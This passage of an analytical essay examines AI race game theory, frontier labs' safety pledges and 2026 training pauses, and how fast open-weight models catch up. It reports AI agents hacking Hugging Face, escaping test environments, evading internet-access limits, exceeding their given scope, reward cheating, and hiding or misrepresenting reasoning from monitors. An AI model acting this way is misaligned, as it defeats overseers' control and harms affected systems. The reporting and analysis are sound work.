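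Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three companies would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again. But the companies in his model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish anyone who breaks the pledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets companies punish violations, which is why it finds that pledges can sometimes hold. Evidence from practice does not settle whether pledges last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

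In Gan's model, publishing every research finding immediately would remove the incentive to race, because all the companies would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also speed everybody up and endanger everybody in the same proportion, so each company, weighing the danger against the benefit, would voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set.

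Real publication would fall short of this. A company that publishes late keeps its head start until then, and private research brings back the incentive to race. Foreign companies could also use the findings. The model assumes that loss of control is the only catastrophe, so it leaves out what malicious users might do with published methods. The model supports the narrower point that sharing discoveries among rivals can weaken their reasons to hurry.

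The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, though it could make it safer. If audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The fall would be smaller than it could be because the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share of computing power for safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent.

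That response is probably exaggerated. The companies use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety and 75 per cent for research, which leaves none for serving customers. They lose no money by doing this in the model because it does not include their current sales. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money to keep racing.

### When states think a race has already begun

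Governments face a similar choice, with military power among the possible gains. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not wait even when deployment risks total ruin. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to its rival. Deploying AGI reduces that state's payoff by 10, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by 200. The expected payoff from deploying first is 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, compared with −100 from letting the rival deploy. The state therefore deploys, although it would be better off if nobody did.

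The expected loss of 100 from a catastrophe is the same whichever state goes first, so it cancels out of the comparison. In this example, a state prefers going first whenever the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment is better than a world without AGI only if the prize is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the harm from a catastrophe doubles to 400, the upper value rises to 420 and the lower one stays at 20. A worse catastrophe therefore enlarges the region without deterring either state. Sharing the prize does help, because the lower value would rise from 20 to 100 if the losing state received 40 per cent of it.

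A state has more reason to hurry if it fears that its rival is careless. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, it sees deploying first as a way to reduce everyone's risk. With the original cost of 200, that difference is worth 20 to the state, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. It becomes more eager to do so as its fear of a catastrophe grows. If the state is right about its rival, going first is the safer of the two options. But both states may believe this about each other, in which case both will hurry.

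Tan's conclusion depends on his explicit assumption that the rival is already accelerating and will deploy if the state does not. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also lets both states choose. Each either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. The next table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states and gives the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Between the two figures in each row, both states racing and both states pausing are stable outcomes, so the result depends on whether the states trust each other.

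| Type of race | Both race if a catastrophe costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the benefit, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A state that expects to lose everything in a catastrophe might well value that loss at more than nine times the gain from winning. By these formulas, such a state would pause even if its rival raced, which Tan's model rules out. The difference comes from what "pause" means. In the first row, a pausing state still beats a racing one 18 per cent of the time, and its victory is always safe, so its pause reduces the risk for everyone. A real moratorium would stop development and leave the pausing state with no chance of winning.

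With that change, the formulas match Tan's result that no level of harm from a catastrophe, however high, makes a state pause while its rival races. But a mutual pause is still stable once that harm exceeds about 2.3 times the value of winning. The two papers differ mainly on whether a state can count on its rival to wait, and both are consistent with the view that a state should not pause if its rival certainly won't.

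Unequal capabilities can also lead the weaker state to race while the leader pauses. Suppose one state's lead is twice the advantage that a state gains by racing while its rival pauses. In the low-luck, winner-takes-all case, the leader pauses however harmful a catastrophe would be, because it is likely to win anyway. The weaker state races if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 3.9 times the value of winning, and it overtakes the pausing leader 18 per cent of the time.

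Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it will be safe, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Their evidence also shows more about public concern than about how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The 15 per cent risk in this model is in that range.

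### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, their case is that racing maximises the danger of war between great powers and of losing control, so that restraint is the only sound strategy for rational states. Its steps can be set out as follows:

1. States race because they think superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage.
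2. If so, a state that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finishes. Racing therefore makes war more likely.
3. Racing also leaves less time to make the system controllable, and the winner would suffer from a loss of control as much as the loser.
4. Because of these dangers, a state does better by holding back with its rival than by racing while its rival holds back.
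5. Each state therefore needs only good reason to believe that the other will hold back too.

The fourth step turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the earlier example, each side got 3 points if both slowed down and 1 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 4 and its rival got 0. If the danger of war and loss of control reduces the 4 to 2, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. It still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race, because it gets 1 instead of 0.

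The trust this takes depends on the value of racing alone. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth 2.9 instead of 2, *q* would have to be above 91 per cent. A small temptation to race can therefore make agreement very difficult even when both sides prefer it.

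Denying the first step, that superintelligence would be decisive, would weaken the case for an attack on the leader, but it would also remove much of the reason to race. The fourth step is easier to dispute. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on an online forum, quotes a 2024 passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that can be used against it. He considered a treaty unstable because "breakout", in which a state abandons restraint and dashes for superintelligence, is too easy. If a lead of a few months is permanent, a successful dash may be worth more than continued restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

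This reply assumes that the state making the dash can control what it builds and that its rival cannot stop it in time. Faster detection would weaken the second assumption, as it does for companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Tan, however, expects verification to slow a race during development but to leave its last stage unstable. *Against racing to AGI* concludes, more hopefully, that racing is in nobody's self-interest and that states should seek cooperation instead. The argument for restraint is strongest early, while neither side is close enough to finish before the other can respond.

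### Race games with people and language models

All these models assume that actors calculate their own interests correctly. Experiments can test what decision-makers actually do, at least in a simple game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with frontier language models in a game where two or more players each run an AI company.

In every round, each company chooses "Safe" or "Unsafe". Safe moves it forward 1 step and costs money, while Unsafe moves it forward 1.5 steps and adds to its risk of a setback. A race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The company that is furthest ahead at the end wins a prize, and companies that tie for the lead share it. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out the prize and everything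 it earned during the race. The researchers use three levels of maximum risk.

A company can beat an always-safe rival with a single Unsafe choice, which over nine rounds gives it 9.5 steps to the rival's 9. The rival can draw level by making one Unsafe choice too, but if both keep doing this, neither gains a lead and both increase their risk. A company that is one full step behind after round five needs two Unsafe rounds to draw level with a safe leader, and it has a 64 per cent chance of getting them before the race ends.

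The paper's main finding is that frontier language models adopt extreme policies, while people vary more. Scientists who use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects could therefore miss much of the variety in how people behave. If executives start asking AI systems when to release a product, companies that consult similar models might all receive the same extreme advice.

The game is less informative about whether real companies would risk a catastrophe, because only a winner can suffer a setback in it, while the catastrophes that worry the economists would also harm losers and bystanders. A company that expects to lose can choose Unsafe without increasing its own risk, so the rules encourage players who are behind to gamble. Still, the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier found that falling behind drives unsafe development, which suggests that people do respond to their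 position in a race.

Real companies also have boards, regulators and employees who can refuse to go along, and their leaders can talk to each other before they choose. A game like this can show how players respond to a rival's lead or a higher risk of a setback under fixed rules, but not how much danger a real company would accept, because players can lose only their winnings.

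## What AI companies have done under competition

How real companies behave is better evidence than any game-theoretic model of how much caution survives competition. The models predict that a company with close rivals will take fewer precautions than it would take alone. They predict less about its promises, because a company gives up nothing by making a promise until it has to keep it. In 2026, promises became weaker while actions became more cautious. In February, Anthropic, the company best known for its safety pledges, withdrew the most important one. From August onwards, Anthropic and OpenAI halted training that they had planned to carry out.

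### Promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied the strength of its safeguards to the abilities of its models. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

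Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Its reasoning resembles that of the race models. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations include protecting model weights against theft by the best-equipped governments, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

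Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is conditional. The company promises to delay development and deployment "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The leader in the 2013 race model behaves the same way when everyone's capability is public. But in that model, the risk of catastrophe is highest when the gap is narrow, and Anthropic's promise no longer applies then.

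Anthropic also promises to take stricter measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. This resembles the pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened this exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had none. For future models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the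 old text gave an impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

One argument for the change, which has little to do with rivals, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, it can publish a report that the risk is high and carry on. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a far more credible warning than such a report. But they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

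Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in use. It also acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause and careless rivals would overtake it. The February change is therefore good evidence that expecting competition leads companies to loosen their promises, but much weaker evidence that competition had loosened the precautions themselves.

Anthropic had also retreated from an earlier commitment. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time its models reached ASL-3, the tier below. When it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy no longer publicly defined ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had changed its approach in October 2024 and that it did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. It revised the policy four more times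 between February and July 2026, though it describes the first of these revisions as minor.

Other developers have also said that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

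If every company has a clause like these, allowing it to relax its commitments when one rival does, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises. One clause in Anthropic's policy works in the other direction. It commits the company to trying to match any rival's more effective safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

### The Pentagon contract

Around the time of the policy change, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

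If a customer can replace a supplier within hours, a supplier that refuses loses the contract and may change little about what the customer does. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors describe the same problem for a firm that would gain nothing by leaving the race. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have been offering the same thing. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics quoted by Axios think OpenAI's agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

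Refusing also had a benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. Some customers evidently reward a company for having limits, an effect the race models leave out. However, app downloads may not make up for a lost government contract.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, holds these companies partly responsible for the competition they face. He told Axios that they had stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, a company can't fully excuse a broken promise by pointing to its rivals, because it helped prevent rules that would have bound them all.

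### The summer's incidents and the first pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorised actions outside their test environments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Google and Meta also escaped theirs. No one has shown that competition caused these failures, and a company without rivals can also set up a test badly. But the failures show that precautions at several leading companies were not good enough for the models they were testing.

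OpenAI reacted first, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It halted the training meant for new products for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August while it studied what Sam Altman described to Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, as "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The expanded monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though it applies to only part of OpenAI's internal use. Six days after restarting the largest run, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

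Anthropic revealed its own slowdown at the end of August. It had stopped using some training environments for several weeks while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

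OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Within days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI set no restart date but said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

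On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was given. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned, but it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

These pauses are evidence that companies can show restraint under competition. OpenAI's framework contained a clause that could excuse weaker safeguards, and Anthropic had just dropped its pledge to pause, yet both stopped work while rivals continued. But they stopped after the harm had occurred, and in at least the August cases they resumed within weeks.

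### Anthropic's delay from November to January

At the end of November Anthropic announced a delay that it said no incident had caused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several separate measures, which some headlines merged into one:

- **Training:** Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data.
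- **Release:** it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested that model further.
- **Self-improvement:** for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety work is exempt.

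Amodei said Anthropic was postponing pretraining mainly to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend and value. He said he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

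Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would reduce a company's chance of winning. In his main scenario, if three companies are level, a one-month head start raises a company's chance by 7.5 per cent × ⅓ × ⅔, or about 1.7 percentage points. A six-week delay would then lower one company's chance from 33 to about 31 per cent. The model's inputs are assumptions, and the real loss could be larger if AI soon speeds up research. The short leads Amodei describes also weaken the clause that Anthropic kept in its policy, because a company that is rarely more than a few months ahead may rarely have a "significant lead".

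UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so the hold on general releases evidently did not cover them.

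Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since outsiders did not see the original date and will not see training begin. The best external evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. It disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches, though sceptical, accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

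It is less certain whether the pause set Anthropic back. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would blow the whistle if it were using the announcement as cover to race ahead.

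The 14-day bar, which Amodei calls an experiment, is a small restriction on self-improvement. About ten weeks passed between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If new frontier models appear that often, the bar keeps each one out of capability research for about a fifth of the time until the next. Researchers can still use the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches found no mention in the essay of outside checks on whether the company follows the rule.

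The speed of the frontier matters most for the race, and one outside measurement suggests it was increasing. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained about 80 per cent of the increase. A company that doubled its pace but stopped entirely for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress that year as it would have made in 92 weeks at its old pace.

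Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year by holding Mythos back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was nearly three times as long, and it applied to a finished model that customers would have paid for.

### What their rivals did

Restraint by two companies does the most good if the others do the same. In September, within 24 hours of Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, the leaders of Google and xAI joined OpenAI in agreeing with him, according to Martin. Their release schedules did not change much. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). xAI had released Grok 4.6 in August. Meta did delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though Mark Zuckerberg implied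 that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Chinese developers also kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, and Xiaomi followed with an open-weight series in September. Neither was at the frontier, but Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones.

These releases don't prove that Google and the others ignored the pauses. Kavukcuoglu attributed much of the improvement in Gemini 4 to investments made six or seven months earlier, so an autumn release mostly reflects decisions from the spring. If a rival slowed down in September, its releases might not show it until March or April 2027. In Gan's model, rivals can respond to a slowdown by either slowing down or speeding up, depending partly on how much the first company slows down.

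The chief executives of Amazon and Microsoft took an unusual position by saying they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier, as Siegler (2026) observed in August in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* Both companies are large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they profit if either succeeds. In the terms of the race models, this lowers their enmity, as a promise to share the winnings would. Giving up the lead may also be easier for them because, as Siegler remarks, they don't have it. Both companies still have teams trying to build frontier models.

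### What employees asked for and feared

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned of a real risk that AI research done by AI would produce systems faster than anyone could learn to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

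Amodei signed the statement, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They gave up little by signing, since they asked only for the means to slow down and did not commit to doing so. The statement could still affect what rivals expect of each other, which matters a great deal if they are in a trust dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

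Some in the industry saw the pauses later that summer as a direct result of the statement, according to Fortune (2026). Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many believe works at OpenAI, asked on X whether the pauses were a success story, then added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." The statement and the worst incident both date from July, so the timing can't show which influenced the pauses more.

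By November, the worry had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Models trained on rewards were getting better at cheating to earn them, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

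The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't show how common their views are among thousands of staff. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

Keeping the strongest models inside AI companies, which some people see as a solution, doesn't stop the companies from using them. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models were also behind the attack on Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said. A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it for research loses revenue but doesn't necessarily slow down, and it may even widen its lead because rivals can't study the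 product. Withholding a model is therefore much weaker evidence of caution than stopping its training or limiting its internal use, as Anthropic said it had done with one model.

### Why the companies slowed down

Observers disagree about why companies have shown this restraint. Some accept the companies' stated reasons, some think the companies were reacting to embarrassing and legally risky incidents, and others think leading companies are using safety to protect their position. These explanations lead to different expectations about how companies will behave.

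| | Real caution | Incidents and liability | Advantage to leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies slow down | Before harm occurs, even if nobody is watching | Soon after something goes wrong | When they are ahead, or have shares to sell |
| What they stop | The most dangerous work, including profitable work | The activity that went wrong | Work that costs them little to postpone |
| When they start again | When the danger has fallen | When they have fixed the fault | When a rival gets close |

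The pauses of August and September fit the middle column best. Both companies stopped soon after their agents misbehaved, mainly paused the kinds of training and testing involved, and restarted, or planned to restart, once they had better monitoring. Liability may have added to the pressure. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AI companies would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models caused damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The extent of OpenAI's September pause fits that column less well. Fixing one agent's internet access would not seem to require halting nearly all work on the most capable models, unless the company had begun to doubt its controls in general.

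Anthropic's winter delay is the best evidence of real caution, because Amodei denies that any incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. But his denial covers only the immediate trigger. The company had spent the summer responding to incidents and finding thousands of flaws in its security, which very likely affected its standards. The delay also became public less than a month after elections in which, according to Johnson, many voters had turned against AI. Still, the delay could be both a response to earlier incidents and a sincere act of caution.

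The suspicion that leading companies slow down to gain an advantage rests heavily on timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) and Stokel-Walker both noted how soon Anthropic's June essay followed its filing to sell shares. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and the November essay appeared eleven days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches lists many such coincidences but admits that it cannot prove anyone planned them.

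An essay published on a random day between September and November would probably also have looked suspiciously timed, because Anthropic had so many releases and financial events in those months. It released products on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 91 days from the start of September to the end of November, 80 fall within eleven days of one of those events.

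Investors' reactions don't settle whether the warnings are meant to sell shares either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the essay came out, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day. In September, AI stocks fell after Amodei's first essay. Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, which would be odd if the aim were to sell shares.

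Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the rules Amodei wants would let established companies set the terms and keep newcomers out. That motive may explain why a leading company would support a law, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the company would delay its own training before any law exists, since the delay slows down no one else and gives rivals time to catch up.

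Siegler mentions that the companies may simply have wanted to control their spending or have run short of computing power. A shortage fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to use a fifth more computing power on monitored models. Still, outsiders cannot easily rule out either explanation for a training run they cannot see.

The desire to keep a competitive advantage seems to limit how cautious AI companies are. Anthropic stopped training a future model but kept selling its current ones. Amodei considers a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it is to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. He also notes that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI invited have not received the full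 "employee-like access" the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei argues that being at the front lets a company make the whole industry safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that the strategy draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices.

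The disagreement depends on the size of that second effect. One of StanislavKrym's readers defended Anthropic with a hypothetical in which things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds the decisive system quickly and 60 per cent of the time if someone else does. If Anthropic is one of three equally strong companies, the chance of a good result is (80 + 60 + 60)/3, or about 67 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if it drops out. Staying in the race therefore adds about seven percentage points. But if the pressure Anthropic puts on the others makes every company's system more than seven points riskier, the world would be better off if it dropped out.

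What Anthropic does in January will provide some evidence about its motives. If it extends the delay while Google is ahead, it will be losing ground to a competitor when its own policy no longer requires it to, and neither a search for advantage nor a response to incidents would easily explain that. If it starts training on schedule without meeting its new security standards, competition will have outweighed the caution it announced. If it starts on schedule and has met the standards, almost any motive could explain the decision, and only people inside the company could confirm that it had met them.

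## How access spreads, and whether few or many should have it

When a company holds a model back, rivals can still build an equivalent, train their own model on its answers or steal it, and some of them will then give the result away. One company's caution can therefore protect others for no longer than the access lag, which is the time between a capability first existing and a wider group being able to use it. In 2026 this lag was usually months.

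### Why more access can mean more inequality

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) traces the spread of AI to the falling cost of training it. In 2017, training a program to label the pictures in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips did more work per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer calculations.

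Falling costs let more actors afford a given capability (the access effect) and give every actor a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

Suppose a large company spends $1 billion to train a model with some new capability, while a smaller firm can spend $10 million and an individual $100,000. Computing per dollar doubles about every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, the cost of the capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The smaller firm can afford it after a little over three years, and the individual after a little over six. But by the time the smaller firm can afford it, $1 billion buys the large company a hundred times as much effective computing as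 it did at the start, so the large company still has a hundred times as much as the smaller firm. If the large company has also doubled its spending every two years, as the biggest investors did in the years before the paper, that ratio has grown to about 300, and the smaller firm is further behind even though it now has the capability.

The leader's advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task would gain little. But in share trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a great deal. A leader may also keep customers who have built their work around its products, even after others catch up.

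### How far behind open-weight models are

Real lags are much shorter than three years because most people wait for a developer with a large budget to release open weights instead of training a model themselves. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, for January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

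*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how well open and closed models can attack computer systems. It uses 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long attack it got as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such tests. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months.

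The newest general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which identifies the day a public closed model first reached each open model's score.

| Source and measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May | Average of the best | 4 months |
| Raschka, general capability, on release (4 November) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days |
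| Raschka, general capability, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, general capability, 3 December | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 (China) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capability, October | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi appears twice because an open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Figures taken on release day show the lag at its smallest. All these figures compare public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. If a capability stays private for four months and open developers take another four to match it, the full lag is eight months.

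Open models are also cheaper to run. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at 28 cents. V4-Pro was much weaker on the long attack, so the saving depends on the job. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports new price cuts by DeepSeek and its Chinese rival MiniMax, which claims to have reduced costs by 70 per cent.

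People who want to run a model at home wait longer, because the leading open models need far more hardware than most people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of earlier frontier models.

### Copying and theft

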